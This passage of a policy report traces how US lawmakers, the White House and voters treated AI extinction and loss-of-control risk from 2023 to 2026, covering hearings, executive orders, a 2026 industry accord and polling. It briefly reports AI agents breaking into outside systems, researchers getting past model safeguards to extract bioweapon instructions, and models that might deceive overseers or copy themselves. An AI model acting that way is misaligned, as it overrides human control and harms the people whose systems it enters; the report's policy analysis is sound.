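Dewey Murdick, who ran Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, agreed about screening but was less worried about chatbots. He thought the information needed to make a dangerous germ was already easy to obtain, so other measures probably deserved higher priority. If he was right, restricting AI models would add little protection, but the evidence at the hearing could not settle the question. Alstott testified that existing AI could assist with biological attacks, but told Hassan that researchers were still working out how large the risk was. RAND was comparing teams with and without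 AI, and he would not comment on the unfinished results.

Murdick also said that superintelligent systems did not exist and nobody really knew how to build them, but that the government should monitor research for signs that this was changing. He thought there was still some time before anything like Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. In the meantime, he recommended collecting reports of harm from AI and urged people worried about present harms to find common ground with those worried about existential ones.

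Romney asked who should be in charge. He said he had understood about half of the recommendations and doubted that senators could draft a bill from them. Alstott replied that existing departments could handle most uses of AI, such as self-driving cars and medicine, but that no part of government was clearly responsible for stopping an AI system that was predictably going to get millions of people killed. He suggested giving that responsibility to an independent agency or to the Department of Homeland Security, Commerce or Energy. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, said that "bureaucratic flexibility" made the hair on the back of his neck stand up, and asked the witnesses to define "responsible AI" well enough for Congress to write it into law.

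Hassan made the most drastic proposal of anyone present, saying that Congress should eventually look at ways to restrict all AI hardware to running fundamentally safe systems. Murdick knew of no clear way to do that.

### The forum on doomsday scenarios

In the autumn of 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, also brought senators together with executives, researchers and campaigners in nine closed meetings called the AI Insight Forums. Hassan repeated a story from the first forum, where a researcher told senators that his team had got Meta's AI system to give instructions for developing a biological weapon, with $800 and a few hours' work. She did not say whether anyone had checked that the instructions would work, and because the meeting was closed, the public could not see how the researcher answered questions about them.

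On 6 December Schumer held a forum called "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Bengio and Russell attended, as did Malo Bourgon, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky works. Opponents of the extinction argument also attended, including Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor who has long thought such fears overblown. Participants submitted written statements, but these don't show what senators asked or found convincing. The title is good evidence that Schumer thought the subject worth a meeting, though this was one of nine forums, and others dealt with jobs, elections, copyright and privacy.

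### How much of Congress's attention the risk received

There appears to be no published systematic count of warnings about extinction or loss of control in congressional hearings or in the Congressional Record, the official account of debates. Without one, nobody can say whether such warnings became more or less common after 2023. A list of quotations cannot replace it, because the compiler selects striking remarks and leaves out how much other discussion surrounded them.

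Senators from both parties took part in these discussions. Romney, a Republican, used stronger language about his own fear than the Democrats Blumenthal and Hassan did. Among other Republicans, Graham wanted licences, and Hawley wanted to let people sue AI companies, putting his case in terms of workers and families. The senators divided more over what the danger was and how far to trust a regulator than by party. But they had chosen to hold or attend hearings on AI, so they may not have been typical of their parties.

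Joy Buolamwini's complaint that hypothetical harms were distracting legislators has some support here. A senator who is picturing AI poisoning a city's water is not asking about a biased hiring program. The proposed remedies support the critics more strongly, because a licence that applies only to the most powerful models would do nothing about a cheap program that a landlord uses to reject tenants.

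The hearings offer less support for the claim that members were fixated on extinction. Much of the questioning in both Judiciary hearings was about elections, children, privacy, artists' pay and the power of large companies. People who follow AI risk remember these hearings because extinction came up, so a random sample of hearings on AI would probably include less discussion of it. Some proposals, such as incident reporting, would have covered both extinction risk and present harms. Blumenthal pointed out in July that AI companies had no duty to report dangerous failures, and all three witnesses nodded when he asked if they should. Murdick wanted incident reports for harms AI was already causing.

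### What reached paper

Hawley and Blumenthal published their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* in September 2023. It kept the licensing idea from the hearings and proposed an independent body to oversee companies that developed advanced general-purpose models or used AI in high-risk settings such as facial recognition. It also proposed letting people sue over harm, denying AI companies the protection of Section 230, limiting exports to hostile countries and protecting children. A licensing body could have tested for loss of control, but the one-page framework was not about extinction. The senators did not turn it into a single comprehensive bill in that Congress.

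Romney returned to the subject in April 2024 with Jack Reed, a Democrat, Jerry Moran, a Republican, and Angus King, an independent. Their *Framework for Mitigating Extreme AI Risks* focused on biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. It applied to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, above the threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The government would oversee the hardware, the development of the model and its release, the three stages Alstott had described to Romney seven months earlier. The senators suggested several agencies that could handle the oversight, including the Departments of Commerce and Energy and a new agency.

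"Extreme" therefore mainly meant misuse for weapons and cyberattacks, and the proposal left out most of what Bengio and Russell had testified about. In December 2024 the four senators and Hassan introduced a bill based on the proposal, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have put a review office in the Commerce Department. The bill died when that Congress ended a few weeks later, and Romney retired at the same time.

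Schumer's forums led to *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, the roadmap he published in May 2024 with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Its best-known proposal was to raise federal spending on AI research outside defence to at least $32 billion a year. The four senators also asked committees to study long-term risk, including how to better define artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking), how likely anyone was to build it, and how large the risks would be. They left it to the committees to write any laws.

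Both sides of the argument over whether existential risk was a distraction criticised the roadmap. Civil rights and consumer groups said that it favoured industry and did too little about discrimination and other present harms. Campaigners on catastrophic risk objected that it imposed no safety requirements on the companies building the most powerful models, after a year in which the heads of some of those companies had asked for regulation. The second complaint is hard to answer, because the Senate's leaders had produced only a list of topics for committees to consider, a year after Altman proposed licensing to the Senate in May 2023 and Amodei told senators in July to have tests in place by 2025 or so.

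Congress did legislate on one concern raised at the hearings, the use of AI in launching nuclear weapons. Blumenthal had spoken of an AI system that responds with nuclear weapons to an attack that never happened, and Russell wanted to ban algorithms that could decide to kill people, especially any attached to nuclear weapons. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision deals with a possible route to an existential catastrophe without using the term, and it does not regulate any AI company.

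The 24-member Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, published the House's main report the same month. Lieu had signed the Statement on AI Risk, but the report has no chapter on extinction or loss of control. Its chapters cover subjects such as privacy, civil rights, energy, farming and health care. The members preferred to proceed in steps and rely on each industry's existing regulators, much as Montgomery had recommended in 2023. They found limited evidence for restricting models that anyone can download, and recommended continued monitoring. Bengio had been far more worried about such models in July 2023, when he quoted Hinton asking whether anyone would let people share nuclear bombs freely if the bombs were software.

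### Loss of control in 2025 and 2026

Hawley and Blumenthal went further in September 2025 than they had in 2023. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. The bill lists loss of control and artificial superintelligence among the dangers to examine. Hawley had kept to workers, consumers and corporate power when Russell raised the problem of control in front of him, so his sponsorship of this bill is better evidence of a change than any quotation from the hearings, though only of a change in one senator.

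In July 2026 AI agents broke into outside computer systems, and members of Congress responded with letters and investigations. These inquiries are weak evidence of concern about existential risk, because a senator can demand an explanation for a break-in without believing that AI could cause extinction. However, three witnesses at a Senate hearing in July 2023 had told senators to prepare for such incidents. Russell asked for a kill switch for systems that broke into other computers, and he, Bengio and Amodei all supported a duty to report dangerous failures.

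## What the White House and federal agencies said and did

At the White House press briefing on 30 March 2023, almost seven weeks before Sam Altman testified in the Senate, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked about human extinction and whether the administration would regulate AI, as the signers of the pause letter wanted. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, replied that the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights already addressed a number of their concerns. The administration had published the Blueprint, a set of principles on safety, civil rights and civil liberties, in October 2022.

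Doocy then turned to Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay in Time. He said an expert was warning that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records laughter, including hers. "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" She answered that there was a comprehensive process in place, a phrase she used five times in the exchange. When he asked whether Biden worried about AI becoming self-aware, she said the administration was taking the subject very seriously. The next reporter apologised for raising "a little more serious topic", the journalist Evan Gershkovich, whom Russia had just arrested.

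Doocy had slightly simplified Yudkowsky's claim. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that everyone would die. Jean-Pierre neither accepted nor rejected this. A few days later, a reporter asked Biden whether AI was dangerous, and he said that it remained to be seen but could be. AI of any kind rarely came up in the briefing room after that. The count used to resolve a Metaculus question by odelaney and PeterWildeford (2024), *How many times will "artificial intelligence" be mentioned*, found 19 mentions in all of the 2024 briefings.

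The administration's talks with AI companies led to voluntary commitments, which Biden announced on 21 July 2023, four days before Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test new models before release, let outsiders do some of the testing, protect the models from theft and develop ways of marking synthetic content. The tests would cover help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, discrimination and a model's ability to copy itself. Self-replication is a loss-of-control concern, so the White House document included a version of the worry that had drawn laughter in the press room in March. Most of the promises applied only to models more powerful than those already on sale, and there were no penalties for breaking them.

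### Executive Order 14110

Biden turned some of these promises into legal duties when he signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), runs to 36 pages. Its opening section lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, weaker competition and risks to national security as dangers of irresponsible use. Only one of the order's eight guiding principles is mainly about safety and security. The provisions closest to existential risk are a definition and a reporting rule later in the text.

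The definition is of a "dual-use foundation model", a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that a developer adjusts in training. To qualify, the model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

- making it much easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
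- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

A model qualified even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using these abilities. This closed a loophole, because users often find ways around safeguards.

The reporting rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. The rule gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing such a model or had shown an intent to do so. The company had to describe its current and planned training, its protections against theft and sabotage, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system do harm. Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming,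 companies had to include any tests they had run on four subjects: helping non-state actors with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence events, and self-replication.

Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, but the developer knows roughly how much computing power it plans to use. The order therefore set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations, each a single piece of arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second, if the machines were in one data centre with fast enough connections. A cluster of exactly that size would reach the main threshold in

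10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

or about eleven and a half days, and the biological threshold in about 17 minutes. Real clusters run well below their theoretical speed, so a general-purpose model would take weeks.

The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, a fifth of the main threshold of 10²⁶ in Biden's order. The order therefore applied to the next generation of models. By outside estimates, the first models above the threshold came out in early 2025, when the order was no longer in force, but companies had to report plans for such models while it was. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but did not finish it.

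Computing power is a crude measure of a model's danger. If a company had used 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the model would have met the order's definition, but the company would not have had to report it under the provisional threshold. It would have had to report a harmless model trained with four times as much computing power. As developers learn to get more ability from the same amount of computing, a growing number of dangerous models fall below a fixed threshold.

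### Which existential concerns the order covered

The order covers both main routes to disaster, misuse and loss of human control. Its first two examples involve misuse. The third describes a model that deceives its human supervisors, which is close to what Bengio and Russell had warned the Senate about in July. The reporting rule adds self-replication to these risks.

The biggest omission is that the government got no power to act on the reports. A company that reported that its model could deceive its overseers and copy itself would have complied with the reporting rule, and the rule would not have stopped it from releasing the model. Lindsey Graham's licensing proposal and Jeff Alstott's proposal to hold back unsafe models would both have let the government block a release. Biden could use existing law to demand information, but a licensing system would almost certainly have needed an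 act of Congress.

The tests would also have missed some existential risks. The four subjects did not include whether a model could improve itself or build a more capable successor, which is central to the usual argument about superintelligence. They also did not include the use of AI to make a dictatorship permanent, which is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. The biological tests covered non-state actors but not governments. People might also lose control without any deception, by handing one decision after another to machines that work well. The order's list of three examples was not exhaustive, so officials could have added to it later.

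### Harris's London speech

Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the day before she attended Britain's AI Safety Summit. According to the White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and with biological weapons that could endanger millions of lives. She said that these threats were often called existential because they could endanger humanity's existence, and that they required global action.

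She then turned to harms that "to many people, also feel existential". Her examples were an older man who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and a young father who goes to prison after biased facial recognition misidentifies him. She asked whether each was not existential for the person or family involved, and whether a flood of disinformation was not existential for democracy. She concluded that "AI safety" should mean dealing with the full spectrum of risk.

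Harris used "existential" both for an algorithm ruining or ending one man's life and for human extinction. Society can still compensate the man's family and fix the algorithm, but nobody could do either after an extinction. If the word covers both, it no longer helps a government decide which danger is worse. Her argument about "safety" was stronger, because an agency with that word in its name would have to choose what to test, and people whom AI was already harming deserved some of its time.

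Harris did not dismiss existential risk in the speech. The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle 'full spectrum' of AI* fairly described her as saying that AI safety had to go beyond existential fears. But both of her examples of threats to humanity involved people misusing AI, and she did not mention machines escaping human control, although the order Biden had signed two days earlier did. A keyword search would overstate the speech's focus on existential risk, because five of her six uses of "existential" were about present harms.

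The United States went further at the summit itself, signing the Bletchley Declaration with China, Britain and others. The declaration recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberate or accidental. It also named the problems of controlling AI and making it follow human intentions.

### The AI Safety Institute

In her speech, Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute, which would set standards for testing AI models. Bloomberg's *Kamala Harris Will Lay Out AI Strategy in London Speech* (2023) reported that the institute would be inside the Commerce Department. It was a technical body with no power to make companies hand over a model or to block a release, so without legislation it depended on their cooperation. Harris called the July commitments "an initial step" and asked Congress to legislate.

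In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not make the tests public or include every leading company. The institute did publish some results, including those from tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it ran with its British counterpart. The testers got around most of the built-in safeguards they tried, which was evidence about misuse but had little bearing on whether a machine might one day resist human control.

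### The Gladstone and RAND reports

The strongest warning with a government connection came from Gladstone AI, a small private company that briefs officials on AI. The State Department had commissioned it to study the security risks of advanced AI. Its report, published in March 2024, drew on conversations with more than 200 people, including employees of leading AI companies. It concluded that weapons made with AI and the loss of control over AI could, in the worst case, pose an extinction-level threat to humanity. The report recommended a new federal agency, a legal limit on the computing power used in training, and a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, meaning the trained numbers needed to run them.

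These proposals went far beyond anything Biden had ordered, and they were not US policy. The report carried a notice that its views were not those of the State Department or the government. Headlines about a "government-commissioned" warning were accurate, but a hurried reader could easily mistake the report's views for the government's. The evidence was hard for outsiders to check. Interviews with insiders can show that people at these companies are worried, but they can't establish how likely the disaster is.

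RAND's assessment, published in October 2024, had a stronger official basis, because Congress had required a study of catastrophic risks in a 2022 law. RAND compared AI with nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. It found that AI could make several of the other dangers worse, destabilise governments and economies, and possibly leave people without control over their future. It recommended a coordinated federal research programme to reduce the uncertainty about how likely an AI catastrophe was. The conclusions were RAND's own, not the government's. Politicians could cite either report as official support for a warning about AI, but only Gladstone's called for emergency measures.

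### From hazard to rivalry with China

Competition was already part of Biden's AI policy in 2023. The opening of his executive order said that rapid progress in AI compelled the United States to lead, for the sake of its security, economy and society. Competition was much more prominent in the national security memorandum he signed on 24 October 2024. Unlike the Gladstone and RAND reports, the memorandum was government policy, and it aimed to keep the United States ahead in AI and to get military and intelligence agencies using the technology faster.

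The memorandum also contained the administration's most detailed instructions on loss of control. It directed the AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models within 180 days. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, malicious behaviour by a model acting on its own, and the ability to automate the development of other models with such capabilities. The 2023 reporting rule had not covered that last item. An accompanying framework barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons, and three weeks later Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people should control such decisions.

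On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission published an annual report urging Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, devoted to racing China to acquire artificial general intelligence. It defined this as AI that matches or surpasses people at every kind of thinking. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint the commission's twelve members, but it only advises Congress. Neither Congress nor the White House had adopted the idea by the end of the year.

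The commission's recommendation is odd given the testimony the Senate heard in 2023. Stuart Russell was worried about how people could keep power over machines more capable than themselves, and a crash programme to build such machines before China would leave less time to work that out. Its supporters could reply that China might build them anyway, with less concern for safety, so slowing down would only give China the lead. That reply needs evidence that China is racing to build the same thing and that the winner could control the result, since coming first would otherwise offer no protection.

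### The revocation of the order and the renaming of the institute

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Republican platform had promised. Three days later he signed another order directing his advisers to immediately review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to write a new plan (Federal Register, 2025). In November 2023, Harris had asked Congress to put the protections into law. Because Congress had not done so, Trump could cancel Biden's reporting rule on his own.

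The new administration was open about the change in priorities. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. In June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

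The centre's work changed less than its name. Its new instructions included making voluntary agreements with companies and testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It would also examine foreign AI systems for security threats and malign influence, which fitted the emphasis on China. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title, but it also called for research into making AI systems easier to understand and control. In December Trump signed an order against state AI laws, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its first sentence says that leadership in AI will promote American "dominance across many domains".

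### Government testing returns in 2026

On 2 June 2026, just over sixteen months after revoking Biden's order, Trump brought back part of its approach with Executive Order 14409. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order created a voluntary process in which companies would give the government 30 days to examine a powerful new model before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials would use a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones qualified. The analysts saw a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from attack. They also warned that the process would miss dangers if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short.

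Three days later Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to make sure the AI systems they adopted were "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, although the June order created no licensing system. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the White House called in the leading companies in August to clear up confusion over the rules.

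### Trump's "hoax" posts and the September accord

Trump addressed existential risk much more directly than Biden's press secretary had. According to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026), by 11 September 2026 he had dismissed the idea that AI threatened humanity and said his priority was staying ahead of China. The next day, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him.

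On 14 September Trump replied in a series of posts. NDTV's *"SICK Conspiracy": Trump Rejects "Hoax" Warnings AI Could End Humanity* quotes him calling the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX". He wrote that the only guardrail needed was a strong and smart president. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and compared the warnings to those about global warming, according to Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*. If presidential attention to existential risk were measured by counting mentions, these posts would make September 2026 a high point, even though Trump was denying that the risk existed.

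His administration was nevertheless negotiating about AI with China, its main rival. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* reports that during Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", though it is not legally enforceable.

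The companies agreed to monitor what their models could do and whether the models behaved as their developers intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team would make sure the monitoring worked, an outside auditor would check it, and a board committee would oversee everything. The companies also agreed to stop models from hacking or gaining access to systems in unintended ways, as AI agents had done that July.

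The accord is closer to the company promises of July 2023 than to Biden's order:

| | Binding on companies? | Main dangers named | Who would see the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitments, July 2023 | No | Weapons, hacking, self-replication, bias | Governments and other companies, in part |
| Order 14110 reporting rule, October 2023 | Yes | Weapons, hacking, evasion of control, self-replication | The federal government |
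| Order 14409 model review, June 2026 | No | Hacking | The federal government |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Weapons, hacking, unintended access to systems | The company's board |

The outside auditor adds to the 2023 promises, because companies had mostly judged their own models. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government would not appoint a common auditor and that the accord sets no single testing method. A company could choose a lenient auditor and an easy test without breaking the agreement. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), thought the White House had moved in the opposite direction from its June order, towards letting companies police themselves.

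The accord is hard to reconcile with the posts Trump had written two weeks earlier. If AI escaping human control is a hoax, there is little reason to ask companies to check whether their models are following human intentions. Perhaps he regards a model that breaks into other companies' computers as an ordinary security problem and rejects only the claim that it could lead to extinction. Many of those warning about extinction see such break-ins as early evidence for that claim.

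Trump also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. Researchers normally reserve the term for machines far more capable than people, but a federal agency may now use it for a chatbot that helps with forms. References to superintelligence in government documents will therefore increase suddenly from October 2026 for reasons unrelated to fear of it.

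On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The duties of the intelligence director, Jay Clayton, include planning for "SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It began by telling AI companies to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

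CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies accepted dates for carrying out the accord at a meeting with the force on 3 December. They agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. By that date, each company also aims to have a committee of its board review whether it is keeping to the agreement.

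## What voters believed and how much it mattered to them

In 2023 pollsters repeatedly found that about half of Americans, and sometimes many more, worried that AI could threaten humanity. But almost nobody mentioned it when Gallup asked people in 2025 and 2026 to name the country's most important problem.

### Polls on extinction and catastrophe

About two months after ChatGPT's release, Monmouth University asked Americans about AI and human survival. YouGov, an online polling company, asked a similar question days after the pause letter, and Reuters and Ipsos did so just before Sam Altman testified to the Senate. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a group that advocates tighter limits on AI, paid YouGov for a poll of voters. The Pew Research Center, which takes no side on policy, asked a milder question about AI in daily life.

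| Date | Pollster and sample | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Monmouth, 805 adults | How worried are you that AI machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race? | 55% very or somewhat worried |
| April 2023 | YouGov, 20,810 adults | How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
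| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos, 4,415 adults | Does AI pose risks to humanity? | 61% yes, 22% no, 17% unsure |
| July 2023 | AI Policy Institute, 1,001 voters | How likely is it that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event? | 86% likely |
| August 2023 | Pew, 11,201 adults | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% more concerned, 10% more excited |
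| August 2024 | Pew, 5,410 adults | The same question | 51% more concerned, 11% more excited |

Much of this worry predates ChatGPT. Monmouth found 44 percent worried in 2015 and 55 percent in 2023. The share of people who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, but it is a poor measure of worry about extinction, because those people may be thinking of privacy or a chatbot's mistakes.

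The 86 percent figure became a talking point. The Center for AI Policy's *Presidential Candidates Disappointingly Quiet on AI* (2024) quoted it in September 2024, along with a finding that 82 percent of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. But respondents asked about a "catastrophic event" could have been thinking of a power cut or a stock market crash.

The question was also hedged twice, because respondents had to say whether it is likely that AI *could* cause a catastrophe. To disagree, they had to think that even the possibility was unlikely. In April, YouGov asked about something AI *will* do, and far fewer people expressed concern. YouGov ran both polls, three months apart, so the difference in wording probably explains more of the 40-point gap than any change in opinion.

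The AI Policy Institute's poll also found that 76 percent of voters thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Monmouth had used almost the same phrase but asked whether people were worried about it, and 55 percent were. Many people accept that something could happen eventually without worrying about it.

### How the answer options and the sponsor matter

Two surveys from 2026 appear to disagree about whether Americans think AI is harmful. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) reported that 43 percent of likely voters expected AI to be more harmful than helpful for humanity, while 36 percent expected the opposite. In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that a clear majority viewed AI negatively. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) gives the figures as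 57 percent bad and 42 percent good.

Most of the difference comes from the undecided. In the Echelon survey, 20 percent said they were unsure, while in the October poll nearly everybody picked a side. Among the people in the Echelon survey who did pick one, the pessimists' share was

43 ÷ (43 + 36) = 54 percent,

which is close to 57. The remaining gap is small enough to come from the different samples, the different wording or the four months between the polls.

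In early 2026, Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* reported an even wider range of results, depending on the question. On the future development of AI, 44 percent of people were optimistic and 41 percent were pessimistic. Asked about AI's long-term impact on society as a whole, only 18 percent were optimistic, while 39 percent were pessimistic and 29 percent were unsure. And 69 percent said that AI would be mostly harmful to people if it became more intelligent than humans.

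Of the Blue Rose results, the 69 percent comes closest to measuring belief in existential risk, but it does not measure it directly. Respondents had to suppose that AI had surpassed humans, whether or not they expected this to happen. "Mostly harmful" could also mean mass unemployment.

Mentioning AI in a survey question can make people more worried. Blue Rose Research found that 52 percent of respondents were concerned about themselves or a family member losing a job in the next year, but 56 percent were concerned when the question was about losing a job in the next year *because of AI*. Losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. With 6,594 respondents, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Similarly, Echelon Insights found that 53 percent of voters opposed a local data centre for services such as online searches and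 video streaming, while 62 percent opposed one for AI.

Sponsors influence poll results mainly by choosing which questions to ask and which answers to publicise. The AI Policy Institute had a reason to ask about catastrophes. Blue Rose tests political messages for their effect on support for Democrats, and its presentation ends with a plan to guarantee new jobs to workers replaced by AI. These interests don't make the results false. Monmouth and Reuters/Ipsos, which have no stake in AI policy, also found majorities who saw AI as a threat to humanity, so that finding looks solid. The 86 percent figure has much weaker support as a measure of fear for humanity's survival.

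### Gallup's most important problem question

Every month Gallup telephones about a thousand adults and asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Gallup sorts the answers into categories, and the one closest to AI is "Advancement of computers/technology".

Almost nobody's answer falls into it. In the July 2026 survey, Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), the category received less than 0.5 percent, which Gallup prints as an asterisk. After weighting, that was about three of the 1,200 people interviewed. Together with the earlier months in Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026), the series runs:

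| Nov 2025 | Dec | Jan 2026 | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 0.5% | 1% | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | 1% | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | under 0.5% |

In a sample of a thousand, two or three extra people can turn an asterisk into a 1, so the readings of 1 percent in December and April are not evidence of a surge. AI probably did not rank much higher during the 2024 campaign, since it ranked this low two years later, when people had heard far more about it.

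The category is an imperfect measure of concern about AI. It could include complaints about children's phone use, and it could miss complaints that machines are taking jobs, if Gallup files those under unemployment. But unemployment and jobs received only 1 percent in July, so even if all of those answers had been about AI, the total would still have been below 2 percent.

The word "today" probably matters more, because someone who expects AI to cause a disaster in 2045 could reasonably leave it out when asked about the problems facing the country now.

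### How 86 percent and almost nobody can both be right

In a group of 1,000 voters that matched both poll results, about 860 would say it is likely that AI could cause a catastrophe, and two or three would name technology as the country's most important problem. Even if those two or three were all among the 860, only about one in 340 of the people who consider a catastrophe likely would name technology. This is only a rough illustration, because the polls were three years apart and one covered voters while the other covered all adults.

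The Echelon Insights poll allows a better comparison, because the same 1,012 people answered both kinds of question. About 435 expected AI to be harmful for humanity. About 10 of the 1,012 chose AI as the country's biggest issue, and about 40 put it first or second. Even if all 40 expected harm, roughly nine in ten of the people who expected harm left AI out of their top two issues.

Part of the explanation is arithmetical. Suppose three invented voters rate how much each issue worries them, from 0 to 10:

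| | Cost of living | Poor leadership | Immigration | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Ben | 5 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Carl | 6 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Average | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 7.0 |

AI has the highest average, but nobody names it as the top problem. If all three voters raise AI to 8, it still scores zero on Gallup's question, but if they raise it to 10, it scores 100 percent. Gallup's question can therefore show no change for years while concern rises steadily, and then jump, which makes it a poor early warning for a party deciding what to campaign on.

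Real voters rank AI lower than Ana, Ben and Carl do. The percentages in Gallup's July table add up to 133, so Gallup records more than one answer from some people, about 1.3 per person on average. If AI were the second-biggest worry for much of the public, some of those extra answers would be about AI. Echelon Insights asked for a second choice directly, and only 3 percent picked AI. Most people who fear AI therefore put several other problems ahead of it.

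Voters who think an AI catastrophe is likely may still have good reasons to give more weight to grocery prices. They see their grocery bills every week and know roughly what a politician might promise to do about them. An AI catastrophe has no known date, and thinking one is likely doesn't mean expecting it soon. It also isn't obvious to most people what a member of Congress could do to prevent one.

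### Surveys of salience in 2026

Other pollsters asked about priorities in different ways in 2026, and AI did badly in nearly all of them.

| Survey | Question | AI | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator, May, 1,500 likely voters in battleground districts | Most important issue for Congress, from a list | 1% first, 2% first or second | Inflation and cost of living, 16% first |
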